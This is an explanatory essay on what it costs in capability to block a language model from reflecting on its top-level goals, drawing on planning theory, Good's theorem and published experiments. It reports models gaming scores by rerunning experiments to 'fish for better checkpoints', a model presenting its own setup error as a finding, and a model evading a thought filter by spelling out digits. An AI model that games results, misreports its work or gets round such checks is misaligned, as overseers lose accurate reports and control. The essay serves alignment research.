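# Capability costs of a model that blocks reflection on its own goals

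## What does it mean for a model to block reflection on its own goals?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and finish tasks. Many models now run as agents, which work through a job in many steps, searching the web, running code and writing notes. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. A model that can reason about everything else in its work can presumably also reason about its own goals, and nobody can say with much confidence what it would conclude.

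A block is any learned or installed process that prevents a model from starting to reason about its own goals or from reaching a conclusion about them. Developers might want a block for safety, or one might form unintentionally. The capability cost of a block is the performance the model loses on ordinary tasks, compared with an otherwise identical model that has no block. If the loss is close to zero, developers can use a block for safety without giving up much performance. If it is large, developers who compete on performance have a reason to remove the block, regardless of what it protects.

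### Drives, goals and the planning stack

Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour rather than by specifying its goals directly. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely and unrewarded behaviour less likely, and it strengthens whatever circuits in the network produced the rewarded behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, call these circuits cognitive patterns. One example is a pattern that triggers a grab whenever trash appears near the centre of view. If grabbing trash earns reward, the pattern gains influence over later actions. A pattern counts as a motivation when it favours actions that it predicts will bring about some result X, which can be as small as a closing bracket after every opening one. In this sense, a model has a goal if we can predict its choices by treating part of it as favouring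 X. This does not imply that the network contains anything that resembles a goal.

One can put a rough number on influence. Disable the pattern, for instance by setting some of the network's weights to zero, and see how far the model's choices move:

$$\text{influence}(p, c) = D_{KL}\big(\pi_{-p}(\cdot \mid c)\;\|\;\pi(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the context, $\pi$ is the model's probability distribution over actions, $\pi_{-p}$ is the distribution with pattern $p$ disabled, and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Mallen and Shlegeris offer this as an illustration and warn that disabling a pattern in this way may not correspond to anything meaningful. Still, it makes the idea of a dominant drive somewhat more concrete. A dominant drive is the learned motive that currently has the most influence on what the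 model does, and that goal reflection might weaken. A different motive may dominate in the next context.

A model will usually have several goals. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, Herd (2025) lists three kinds of training that a near-future agent would go through: training to be helpful, harmless and honest, to pursue whatever goal the prompt sets, and to solve hard problems by reasoning. The resulting drives may conflict. Evidence from existing models is mixed but also suggests that they have several goals. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Mikaelson and colleagues in which most models lacked a unified preference structure. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that later and larger models in the Qwen family cluster more tightly on a ten-part scale of human values than earlier and smaller ones. So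 training does shape values, and apparently makes them more rigid, but a tight cluster does not show that one value overrides the others.

Now take an agent whose user wants a report on whether a product is any good (the case is adapted from Herd). Partway through the job, its goals might look like this:

1. Be helpful, harmless and honest.
2. Do what this user asks.
3. Judge the product against its competitors.
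4. Sort the customer reviews into real and fake.
5. Open the next review.

This chain, from the highest-level goal through subgoals to the current action, is the planning stack. If the fake reviews turn out to be too good to spot, a competent agent gives up on sorting reviews, returns to item 3 and looks for laboratory tests instead. James Lucassen's essay *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (February 2024) calls this "stepping back", which means abandoning an approach and returning to a higher level of the stack to choose another. People do this constantly and at every level, as when someone gives up on fumbling for a light switch and fetches a phone torch, which is one of Lucassen's examples.

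The agent set items 3 to 5 itself and can look them up in its notes, but item 1, at the top of the stack, is only a label for dispositions that training spread across the weights, and the label may be wrong. Herd describes an agent that finishes a subgoal, asks "Why was I doing that?", finds the answer one level up, and repeats this until it reaches the user's request. Usually it then hands over the report. But it could also ask why it follows user requests at all, and the only answer it has is that it just does. Herd thinks it is reasonable to expect the agent to hand over the report, but not to expect that it will do so every time.

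### What counts as goal reflection

Goal reflection means examining one's own highest-level goals or values, including conflicts between them, in a way that could change them. Lucassen calls this value-reflection and describes it as finding cases where value intuitions conflict, then refining or abandoning one of them. For example, someone who thinks hard about the trolley problem might give up the distinction between causing harm and allowing it.

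Suppose the user requesting the product report turns out to be the seller, and wants a complete and honest report that mentions no safety complaints. Helpfulness and honesty then conflict. The agent might refuse or comply out of habit. It reflects on its goals if it asks which should take priority and the answer could change how it weighs them.

Much of what engineers call "self-reflection" leaves a model's goals unexamined. The self-reflection module in *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (2026), for example, checks the agent's work. It compares each proposed action with the list of currently valid ones, repairs or drops invalid actions, and checks for loops and actions that have no effect. When the agent seems stuck, a critic supplies a short list of things to do instead. Switching from customer reviews to laboratory tests is reconsidering a subgoal. Neither process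 changes items 1 and 2.

The boundary is less clear than these cases suggest. Another of Lucassen's examples of value-reflection is a chatbot that declines to help build a nuclear bomb after deciding that harmlessness can sometimes come before helpfulness. By that standard, a model reflects on its goals a little whenever it reasons through a difficult refusal, and a block that covered the whole definition would remove reasoning that developers want.

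### Reflective and unreflective alignment

An aligned model is, loosely, one that behaves as its developers intend, and Lucassen distinguishes two things people might mean by that. Reflective alignment is meant to survive the model's examination of its own values. Unreflective alignment is good behaviour that holds only as long as the model does not examine its goals closely, so developers who rely on it might want to block that reflection. Unreflective alignment comes in degrees, since a model's good behaviour might survive a little reflection but fail under a lot.

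He thinks most practical work aims at the unreflective kind of alignment. When people say that training on human feedback made GPT-3 more aligned, they mean that it is friendly more often and that attackers must work harder to get something nasty out of it. They are not predicting what GPT-3 would value after studying moral philosophy at length.

Lucassen does not mean "unreflective" as a criticism. He guesses that this approach is the more promising one, because the reflective approach requires either exactly the right values at the first attempt or a delicate arrangement of preferences that keeps the model open to correction. The drawback is that an unreflective model stops being aligned if it thinks certain "forbidden" thoughts, so someone or something has to keep it from thinking them.

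Whether real models are in this position is disputed. Lucassen argues that a model's values are a collection of conflicting heuristics, that a reflecting model would try to resolve the conflicts, and that the resulting values could be far from the original ones, just as moral philosophers who try to systematize common sense sometimes reach very strange conclusions. A commenter on the essay doubted the second step, suspecting that the urge to resolve inner conflicts is a human trait that most other minds won't share. Herd lists some benign conclusions a model might reach, such as that its goal really is to follow instructions. The loss of capability doesn't depend on who is right, because a block interferes with ordinary work just as much when the thought it stops is harmless as when it is dangerous.

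### Where a block could come from

Developers could train a model not to reflect on its top-level goals. In Herd's sketch, they would grade the steps of the model's reasoning as well as the result, and make thoughts about those goals as rare as other prohibited content. They might also provoke such thoughts in many different ways during training and penalise each one. Or they could leave the weights unchanged and add a filter that discards any continuation containing a forbidden thought and samples another. But developers also want the model to reason well about subgoals and about what the user meant, so the block must stop thoughts about top-level goals without impeding that reasoning. Herd's intuition is that such a block would eventually fail in a brilliant general reasoner that lacks self-understanding, though he hopes he is wrong.

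A block could also arise as a side effect of ordinary reinforcement learning on long tasks. An agent that drops its assigned task halfway through earns no reward, so this training discourages changing goals and, indirectly, thinking about changing them. As Herd points out, this pressure fades once the behaviour stops appearing in training, which leaves an inhibition only about as strong as training required. The same training also encourages some reflection on goals, because an agent does better when it thinks carefully about what its goal means.

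Finally, a dominant drive may prevent reflection on itself, even without any intent to scheme. Choosing what to think about next is a decision, so the drives that steer other decisions steer this one too. If the reporting agent's strongest drive is to finish the report, it finds a line of thought that threatens the report unappealing from the start and doesn't pursue it. A comment on *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain like model based RL AGI* makes this point about people. Judging thoughts by one's present values helps keep good values from decaying, but it also protects shallow ones. For example, someone whose "peace and harmony" is really cowardice may refuse to consider that. Extending this observation from humans to language models is conjecture.

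### Thinking it, writing it, acting on it

An agent whose chain of thought contains no reflection on its goals does not necessarily block such reflection. It may never think about its goals, or it may do so in its internal computation without writing the thought down. An agent may also write down a thought about its goals and then act as though it had not.

In *The Reasoning Trap*, a position paper, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that training on human feedback may change what a model writes without changing what it thinks. Such training grades output, so it can punish a model for saying that it recognises a test but not for recognising one, and it may only teach the model to keep quiet. This is an argument, not a finding. Lucassen proposed a test that shows how this could happen in practice. A model is asked for the prime factors of 20, and a filter discards any text that mentions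 a composite factor. If the filter looks only for digits, the model can write "ten" instead of "10" and reason as before.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) measured the gap between the values GPT-4o professes and those its replies express. The two matched at a rate of 0.4511 when it answered directly and 0.4219 when it reasoned first. The three-point drop is small, and GPT-4o is an old model, but one would have expected reasoning about values to help.

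These conditions affect capability differently. A model that never thinks about its goals loses whatever benefit those thoughts would have provided. A model that has the thoughts without writing them down keeps most of the benefit but uses some computation to conceal them. A model that writes them down and then ignores them uses computation without any benefit. Training against written goal reflection could produce any of these results, so a small measured drop in capability might only mean that the training failed to block the reflection.

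### Four sources of cost

The most obvious loss is useful reflection. Herd argues that a model will always understand its own goals imperfectly, because network weights represent goals imprecisely, and that understanding a goal poorly makes it harder to achieve. An agent that cannot consider how honesty and helpfulness fit together will handle the seller's request worse than one that can. This loss should appear mainly on tasks where goals conflict or are unclear.

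Over-blocking means stopping useful thoughts because they resemble the blocked kind, and it can affect any part of a model's thinking. A block on goal reflection should stop the model from asking "Why was I doing that?" about its top-level goal, but the same question is useful when the model asks it about a subtask several levels down. Lucassen imagines an evil mastermind who rewires him in his sleep to want nothing but an enormous mound of dirt. The mastermind must stop him from wondering why he is shovelling, but a crude intervention might also stop him from breaking off for water, and he would die before the mound grew large. A narrow block, if anyone can build one, would avoid this by stopping goal reflection and leaving nearly all other thinking unchanged.

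Blocking reflection also requires continuous detection, because nothing can stop a thought without first recognising it, at least in outline. Sahoo and colleagues observe that rules of inference work the same way on premises about chemistry and premises about oneself, so a block can't rely on the form of the reasoning and has to check its subject. (They also claim that no general method can improve reasoning about the world while provably keeping reasoning about the self where it was. That is a stretch, because a rule can be valid everywhere without a trained network applying it equally well everywhere.) Detection takes capacity on every step, including the vast majority where there is nothing to find, whether it happens in a separate monitor or in the model's own weights.

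A block can also waste effort by making a problem unsolvable. The seller wants completeness, honesty and no safety complaints. No way of sorting the reviews can satisfy all three demands, so the agent has to decide which one should give way. If the block prevents that decision, the agent may keep re-sorting the reviews. In the comments on his essay, Lucassen described a version of this problem that would break the whole strategy, in which an AI puts more and more effort into getting around the block until it either succeeds or is useless for anything else.

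Blocking reflection could also save computation, since an agent that ponders its own nature during a task is doing something the user didn't ask for. Herd suggests that, for this reason, methods for controlling reasoning may reduce capability only slightly or even improve it. Whether blocking reflection helps or hurts capability, and by how much, is therefore an empirical question.

### The cost has not been measured

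As of December 2026, no known published experiment compares a model that has such a block with an otherwise identical model that lacks one. Nearly three years ago, Lucassen's essay proposed applying the best available censorship to a model for a long stretch and becoming concerned if its performance on long tasks starts to suffer. In August 2024, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues published a paper of the same title on two risk factors, the tendency to step back when priorities would change and the instability of preferences. By Herd's account, their experiments tested whether GPT-4-era models move sensibly from subgoals to parent goals, and did not directly study reasoning about top-level goals. As of September 2025, Herd had found no study that did. Tim Hua's *People Can Start Investigating AI Value Reflection and Systematization* describes even measuring value reflection as only now becoming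 possible, and offers a project proposal, not results.

Research from 2026 comes close to filling this gap but does not fill it. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* reports that models given a self-contradictory identity in their instructions can still prefer it when offered a coherent one, though this effect is weaker in smarter models. The result helps show whether models resolve their own conflicts, but not how leaving those conflicts unresolved affects their capabilities. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation, in 54 separate runs. Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept reappearing among the values the models wrote down, in one run through more than 100 revisions. The two Claude models declared themselves finished in every run, while GPT-4o did so in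 only 11% of its runs. But the finding about values is based on the text of the prompts, not on how the models then behaved, and Stroganov did not try to stop any model from examining its values.

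## Does good planning require an agent to question its goals?

With no direct measurement of the capability cost, the main reason to expect a large one is an argument that Lucassen made in early 2024. He thinks the skill that gets an agent through a long task is the same skill that would lead it to examine its goals. If so, a developer can't remove goal reflection without damaging planning. The argument has four steps:

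1. Long tasks require stepping back at the right times.
2. An agent that learns to step back well will do so almost everywhere, including in situations that its training never covered.
3. Its own top-level goals are among the things it will step back from, so it will reflect on them.
4. Goal reflection upsets unreflective alignment.

The last step is true by definition, and it explains why a developer might want a block. How much the block reduces capability depends on the other three steps.

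### From long tasks to every task

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, using a suite of 170 tasks that both people and agents attempted. If the trend at that time continued, agents would be able to handle more than a month of work (167 hours) sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Plans for a month of work almost always change before the month ends.

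An agent that never steps back is doing a depth-first search. It follows one line to the end before trying another, and on a large problem it may never reach the end. An agent that steps back after every move is close to doing a breadth-first search, which explores every option a little at a time without finishing any. AlphaGo, the Go program, avoided both extremes by following a branch of possible moves only as long as it looked promising. Lucassen claims that any agent good at long tasks needs to do something similar.

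Lucassen and colleagues call this ability dynamic planning and contrast it with static planning, the ability to write a good plan at the start. An agent with only static planning can do tasks where the first plan more or less works. They describe the importance of dynamic planning as speculative, although it is hard to imagine a month-long project without it.

The second step relies on a rough theory that a capability generalises further when its training data is more plentiful and more varied. Stepping back gets plenty of varied training data because it is useful in almost any task and at every level of planning. Lucassen noticed himself doing it at least six times in thirty seconds, in activities as different as looking for a proof and dealing with hunger. He also argues briefly in a footnote that an AI that does original work has to be good at seeing through illusions nobody listed in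 advance, so it would be unwise to rely on it missing the ones its developers want to keep.

There is weak evidence that success on long tasks doesn't depend mostly on one general skill. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the length of task agents can handle may differ by a large factor from one domain to another. If one general skill mattered most, the differences should be smaller. The evidence is weak because agents also know more about some domains than others, which could explain the differences.

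### The counterfactual priority change criterion

To get from subgoals to top-level goals, Lucassen needs the claim that an agent should step back and reconsider as soon as doing so would change what it does next. Suppose the agent from the product report is sorting customer reviews and finds that the fakes have become too good to spot. If it reconsiders too late, it wastes the sorting it did after the point where reconsidering would have made it stop. If it reconsiders too early, it decides to keep sorting and has wasted the time it spent thinking.

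Lucassen and colleagues turn this into the counterfactual priority change criterion, or CPC criterion. An agent should step back if and only if its planning stack contains some item such that making a new plan from that item down, using everything the agent now knows, would give it a different current action. In symbols, the condition is

$$\exists\, i:\quad \text{last}\big(SP(I_t,\, S_{1:i})\big) \neq \text{last}(S)$$

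Here $S$ is the planning stack, $S_{1:i}$ is its top $i$ items, $I_t$ is the information available at time $t$, and $SP$ is a static planner that takes a partial stack and fills in the rest. "Last" selects the lowest item, which is the action under way. The criterion is counterfactual because it concerns what the agent would decide if it re-examined its plan, whether or not it does. It assumes only that the agent is better off when it wastes less time. The agent needn't maximise anything or have consistent goals.

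The paper also gives an algorithm that applies the criterion by brute force. Line by line, it goes like this:

1. Let $S$ be the current stack of goals.
2. Let $I_t$ be what the agent knows now.
3. Let $SP$ be a static planner.
4. Go through the stack from the top, with $i$ running from 1 to the number of items.
5. Each time, cut the stack off after item $i$ and call the part above the cut the prefix.
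6. Run the planner on the prefix and compare the lowest item of the new plan with the lowest item of $S$.
7. If they differ, stop, and return the prefix followed by the new plan.
8. If they never differ, return $S$ unchanged.

As printed, line 7 runs the planner on the prefix without its last item. This doesn't fit the test in line 6, and it would give the planner an empty stack on the first pass. It is almost certainly a mistake, and the list above corrects it.

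In the product report, the stack runs from "be helpful, harmless and honest" (item 1) down to "open the next review" (item 5), and the agent has just learned that it can't tell fake reviews from real ones. On the first pass, the prefix is only item 1, and the planner generates new items below it: do what the user asks, judge the product, find laboratory tests, search for one. The new last item, "search for a laboratory test", differs from "open the next review", so the algorithm stops and returns the new plan.

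On the way it unnecessarily rederived items 2 and 3. A loop that started from the bottom would have found that sorting reviews still requires opening the next one, moved up a level, found that judging the product no longer requires sorting, and stopped there without touching items 1 and 2. But this saves time only when something has gone wrong at a low level. If nothing has, the agent must check every level up to the top to be sure.

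The argument applies to goals because a model whose alignment is unreflective has a high-level item in its stack that it would abandon on inspection, and abandoning that item would change what it does. The CPC criterion is therefore already satisfied, and it stays satisfied until the model inspects the item. By this standard, a model that behaves well only because it never inspects its goals is planning badly. Lucassen and colleagues call such a model suboptimality-aligned, meaning that it acts as intended only because of some flaw in its reasoning. Correcting the flaw would improve the model's planning but end its good behaviour, so a block on reflection would work by keeping the flaw in place.

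### How often to check

Running a planner at every level before every action would be slow and use a lot of compute, and Lucassen and colleagues don't expect real agents to do it. They predict that agents will come closer to the criterion as they become more capable. A toy calculation shows how much agents could gain by coming closer to it.

Suppose that an approach goes dead with probability 0.02 at each step. Every step spent on a dead approach is wasted, the agent only finds out when it checks, and a check takes as long as one step. If the agent checks after every $n$ steps, and replaces the approach whenever it turns out to be dead, its loss per working step is

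$$L(n) = \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(1 - 0.98^k\big)\right)$$

The 1 is the effort the check takes. Each term of the sum is the probability that by step $k$ the approach can no longer succeed.

| Steps between checks | Expected dead steps between checks | Loss per working step | Share of total time spent on live work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 49% |
| 10 | 1.04 | 0.20 | 81% |
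| 100 | 57.5 | 0.58 | 42% |

An agent that checks after every step spends half its time checking. One that checks every hundred steps completes fewer useful steps in the same time, because it spends more than half its time on approaches that have already failed. An agent that never checks completes about 49 useful steps on average, however long it runs. The best interval is about ten steps. When failures are rare, the best interval is generally close to $\sqrt{2c/p}$, where $c$ is the cost of a check and $p$ is the probability of failure per step.

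The same rule applies to each level of the stack. Suppose the agent's understanding of what its user wants goes wrong only once in 10,000 steps. Then the best interval between checks is about 140 steps, and many tasks will end before the first check. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that a check always gives the right answer, which is optimistic for something as vague as a goal. Still, it suggests that a good planner should rarely examine the top of its stack, and that blocking it from doing so would barely reduce its performance on short tasks. On long tasks, the loss depends on the value of the information the checks would have provided.

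### What if the top goal is unclear?

An approach can only fail relative to the goal it serves. Sorting reviews failed as a way of judging the product, but item 1 serves no higher goal that it could fail to achieve. The algorithm never replaces item 1 either, because every prefix begins with it. Lucassen's example of a goal that an agent might step back from is "do what the humans tell you", which he treats as serving some further goal. If following instructions is the model's top goal, then stepping back, however general, gives it no reason to stop following them.

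Herd's 2025 essay *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* argues that an agent can have reason to question its highest goal even without a further goal to serve. An agent that misunderstands its goal will choose the wrong subgoals, and a trained model's top-level goal is only a loose label for what its weights encode, so the model has good reason to find out exactly what the goal is. Herd concedes that this questioning makes no sense if the only possible result is a different goal, since a robot that wants to fetch the coffee won't fetch it if it decides to do something else. He concludes that unclear goals deserve more analysis than clear ones, whereas some people hope that a model with no clearly defined goals will have nothing to think about.

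This fills the gap in Lucassen's argument fairly well. The planner can take "be helpful, harmless and honest" as given, but it can't plan from those words without deciding what they require. When the seller asks for an honest report that leaves out the safety complaints, what the planner writes depends on how it interprets those words.

Long-term planning gives an agent another reason to question its goals. Someone who wants to make a billion paperclips and collect a million stamps must decide which to work on first, even though neither goal is unlimited. Herd thinks that an agent that notices its goals competing in this way has a reason to start ranking them immediately, before it neglects a more important goal for a less important one. It would also want to be confident in the ranking before committing its future self to it, which requires examining the goals.

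The answer depends on whether an agent can clarify a goal without changing it. A commenter on Herd's essay pointed out that people can reason about thirst, and even wish they never felt it, but can't decide to stop being thirsty. Developers have put an enormous amount of computation into making models follow instructions, and the commenter argued that models may be no more able to reason their way out of following them than people are to reason their way out of thirst. Herd similarly allows in a footnote that inspecting a goal more closely might only refine its nuances and boundaries.

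If that is right, developers wouldn't need to block models from thinking about their goals. But with goals this vague, it is hard to distinguish clarifying a goal from changing it. Suppose the agent concludes that "helpful" was never supposed to cover sellers who hide safety complaints. The agent thinks it has only clarified its goal, but it now behaves differently, and an observer couldn't tell this from a change of goal. A block strict enough to prevent goal changes would also prevent clarifications like this one.

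Herd says that current models frequently fail because they don't understand their own goals, but he gives no figures. On most tasks, the exact meaning of the top-level goal makes no difference; for example, a model can fix a bug without a theory of helpfulness.

### The 2024 experiments

Lucassen and colleagues tested parts of the argument in August 2024 with three experiments on models that are now very old. None of the experiments blocked a model from reflecting on its own goals.

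The main experiment measured how closely a model's behaviour follows the CPC criterion. The team gave the model quadratic equations that don't factor, told it to try factoring first and switch to the quadratic formula if necessary, and let it write out its reasoning. GPT-4 then judged where the model changed method in each transcript. It was 98.5% accurate at this on a test set of artificial transcripts.

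Next, the team cut the transcripts off at regular intervals and asked the model whether it should switch, given what it had written so far. The model answered once after reasoning and once with a single token, which approximates the quick check a real agent might use. A model that followed the criterion perfectly would say yes at the point where it actually switched and no everywhere else.

GPT-4 answered yes noticeably more often just before the switch. GPT-3.5-turbo did not, and its curve was so close to the reverse of the ideal that the team suspected a bug. They read the transcripts and found a lot of bad reasoning but no bug. The difference between the models fits the prediction that more capable models step back at better times. But the team tried several wordings of the question, which often gave conflicting results, and had to pick one arbitrarily. The task was also easy in the most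 important respect, because the prompt already named the method to fall back on. The model only had to detect that factoring wasn't working and go up one level.

The second experiment used a three-armed bandit, which is a choice among three slot machines with unknown payouts. The average payouts were 50, 100 and 150, and the team made the problem harder by adding more random variation. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o played under four sets of instructions:

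- choose at random
- use intuition
- try each arm once and then always take the one with the best average
- follow a standard algorithm that gives a bonus to arms it has rarely tried.

GPT-3.5-turbo did worst throughout. No version of GPT-4 consistently beat the others, and none of the models reliably settled on the best arm. GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo did better when they answered immediately than when they reasoned first. The team didn't have enough data for statistical tests.

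While the team was still designing this experiment, models that relied on intuition tended to pull the first lever repeatedly, because its payout looked high and they never compared it with the others. The team fixed this clear failure to step back by rewriting the prompts to encourage exploration. That was sensible for measuring the models' best performance, but it also removed from the data a good example of what they were studying.

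The third experiment was about preference cycles. A player who prefers card A to card B, B to C, and C to A has a cycle, and an opponent can exploit it by selling them the same cards over and over. The team asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to choose between every pair of cards in random sets of six from the card game Dominion, then asked whether they wanted to remove each cycle that turned up. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo and, unlike GPT-3.5-turbo, chose to remove every one under all six wordings of the question.

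Lucassen and colleagues read this as a sign that more capable models are more likely to abandon unstable preferences once they examine them. That seems too strong. A preference for one Dominion card over another is a belief about how to win, so a model that drops a cycle in those preferences is correcting a mistake about means. It might treat a conflict between honesty and helpfulness quite differently. In an earlier essay, Lucassen imagined a much more relevant test, in which GPT-4 would get 1,000 cases where helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty conflict and would think until its values settled. He expected it to refuse to choose most of the time.

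### What newer models do when an approach fails

The best recent evidence on stepping back comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol did better, achieving 15% of that technique's improvement after an adjustment for speed.

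When the models got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, instead of looking for a better idea. Both recognised that this would inflate their results, and Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

This looks like the lever problem from 2024 on a much larger budget. But both models knew that their methods weren't working, and they may instead have stepped back from "find a better technique" to "get a higher score", then made a new plan based on the wrong goal. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

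A newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, made the opposite mistake: by the CPC criterion, it stepped back too early. It had probably seen the paper in training, and it began to implement the paper's technique. The technique works, but the model gave up on it after several negative experiments.

Other tests at Epoch suggest something similar. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from the group's own work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported this as a key finding about the models it was testing. Checking its own setup once would have caught the error.

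The November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), covered six models. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

Game results are more mixed. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models showed little sign of learning from experience when they played the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by October the best models were winning more than 90% of their runs at the basic difficulty of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game they had struggled to beat six months earlier.

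Agents can also catch their own mistakes. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which research agents shared a preprint server. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours of posting them.

None of these tests was designed to isolate stepping back, and each failure could have other causes. But the results do count against a strong version of Lucassen's first step. Frontier models do a lot of useful work even though they step back unreliably, so stepping back reliably can't be strictly required for usefulness. It probably is required for doing the work as well as a good employee would.

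The capability loss from a block is also harder to detect today, because an agent loses far more by not reconsidering its answer limit, two or three levels above its current task, than by never reconsidering its values. A comparison of current models with and without a block might therefore show almost no difference, but the difference could grow as models get better at the lower levels.

### People, and Lucassen's own doubts

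Lucassen acknowledges that his argument needs every step to hold, so the uncertainty compounds. Someone who gives each of the first three steps an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it, should put the probability of this kind of capability cost at only about 51%. He also worries that he is reasoning from how human thinking feels. An AI might do well on long tasks by making very good decisions or by being very fast, with little need to backtrack. He says that claims that AI will never manage something without a particular human-like ability have a poor track record, although he notes in a footnote that he found no examples in ten minutes of searching.

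The doubt he takes most seriously is based on how people behave. They step back constantly and well on small tasks, but much less well on large ones. They follow default paths for years and put huge effort into purposes that no longer make sense. If stepping back spread as evenly as his second step implies, someone who can give up on a light switch after a few seconds should be about as good at giving up on the wrong career. Yet human-level intelligence is plainly useful. This suggests that an agent can be useful if it steps back well only on small tasks, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to block only the top of the planning stack. It doesn't show that such an agent would lose nothing. A commenter on the essay described finishing a neuroscience degree when a little reflection would have shown them, a couple of years earlier, that it was useless for their goals.

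The same commenter's better objection was that people usually step back because something has failed. Small things fail all the time, but most life plans are fairly easy, so they seldom fail outright and people have little reason to question them. The work that developers want from advanced AI is hard, and on hard problems whole approaches fail. Jeremy Gillen, whose list of goals a model might learn appears in Herd's essay, describes how training could reinforce this. If a model usually solves apparently impossible tasks by stepping back and asking which assumptions it can drop, it may learn to do the same with its moral constraints.

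Lucassen conceded that the comparison with people was weaker than he had thought. He had started to reply that total failure had made him abandon large parts of his research plans but had never led him to question whether he should be doing the research, then realised that it had. He still believed that developers could control when a model steps back, and that they would just have more dangerous attempts to catch. If the commenter is right about what triggers high-level reflection, a block would intervene most often on the hardest tasks, where stepping back is also most useful.

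## When does an agent lose by not examining its goals?

A blocked thought might have given the agent useful information, or it might have made the agent lose its goal. Whether the agent is worse off without the thought depends on how likely each outcome was and how much each would have mattered. In decision theory, the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximises expected utility (the average payoff, weighted by probability) never expects to do worse by taking free information before it decides.

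### Good's theorem

Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Good was answering a puzzle the philosopher A. J. Ayer had posed about a racehorse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only the name of its jockey, and another given everything we know about the race. Both numbers are correct relative to their evidence, so why should we use the second when we bet? Good answered that we can expect to win at least as much that way. Frank Ramsey had proved something similar in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

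The proof is short. Let $a$ stand for an act, $h$ for a hypothesis about the facts and $e$ for a possible result of looking. An agent that chooses now must pick one act to cover every case, so it can expect

$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_a \sum_e \sum_h P(h)\,P(e \mid h)\,U(a,h)$$

The sum over $e$ changes nothing yet, because the probabilities of the results add up to 1 under each hypothesis. An agent that looks first can pick a different act for each result, so it can expect

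$$V_{\text{look}} = \sum_e \max_a \sum_h P(h)\,P(e \mid h)\,U(a,h)$$

The two formulas differ only in the order of the maximum and the sum over $e$. The second can't be smaller, because an agent that looks can still pick the same act whatever it sees. It is larger unless a single act is best for every possible result.

This guarantee is about expected value, so true information can still leave someone worse off in a particular case. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) imagines someone who thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 in any weather, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so they plan to stay in. Then they learn that it isn't raining, which raises the expected value of going out to 10. They go out, but it is windy, so they get 6 instead of the 8 they would have had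 indoors.

The theorem can apply to goal reflection even though reflection brings in no new observations. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms shows that the result also holds for an agent that only thinks, provided it regards the thinking as a way of learning. Roughly, this means its current probabilities must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to end up with.

### The assumption that reflection can break

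The proof also assumes, among other things, that the agent doesn't spoil something by examining it. Skyrms's example of how this can fail is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. He lights it to make sure it is dry, so it is already used up when he needs it.

The agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best act by the utilities it has now. Skyrms gives the example of a compulsive loser, who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst act available. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth explicitly states the condition that the utility function stays fixed through learning.

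Goal reflection can break this condition. An agent that replaces its goal while reflecting may have perfectly accurate beliefs and serve its new goal well, but by the standard of the old goal it may do no better than the compulsive loser. If $a'_e$ is the act that the new goal favours after result $e$, then reflecting is worth

$$\sum_e \sum_h P(h)\,P(e \mid h)\,U(a'_e,h)$$

to the old one. The maximum has disappeared, because nothing is choosing acts to maximise $U$ any more, and the comparison with choosing now can go either way.

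Good's agent was safe because it could always ignore what it learned. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows how much this matters for cautious agents that use a range of probabilities and judge each option by its lowest expected value. Free information can't hurt these agents if they may ignore it, but it can if they have to act on it. An agent can't ignore a replaced goal the way it can ignore a weather forecast, because it now uses the new goal to decide what to ignore.

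### Clarifying a goal and replacing it

When a seller asks an agent for an honest report that leaves out the safety complaints, the agent might work out what being helpful and honest requires in this case. That helps it pursue its present goal, as any relevant information would. But if it decides that honesty never mattered and stops valuing it, that is a loss by the standard of its present goal, however good the argument was.

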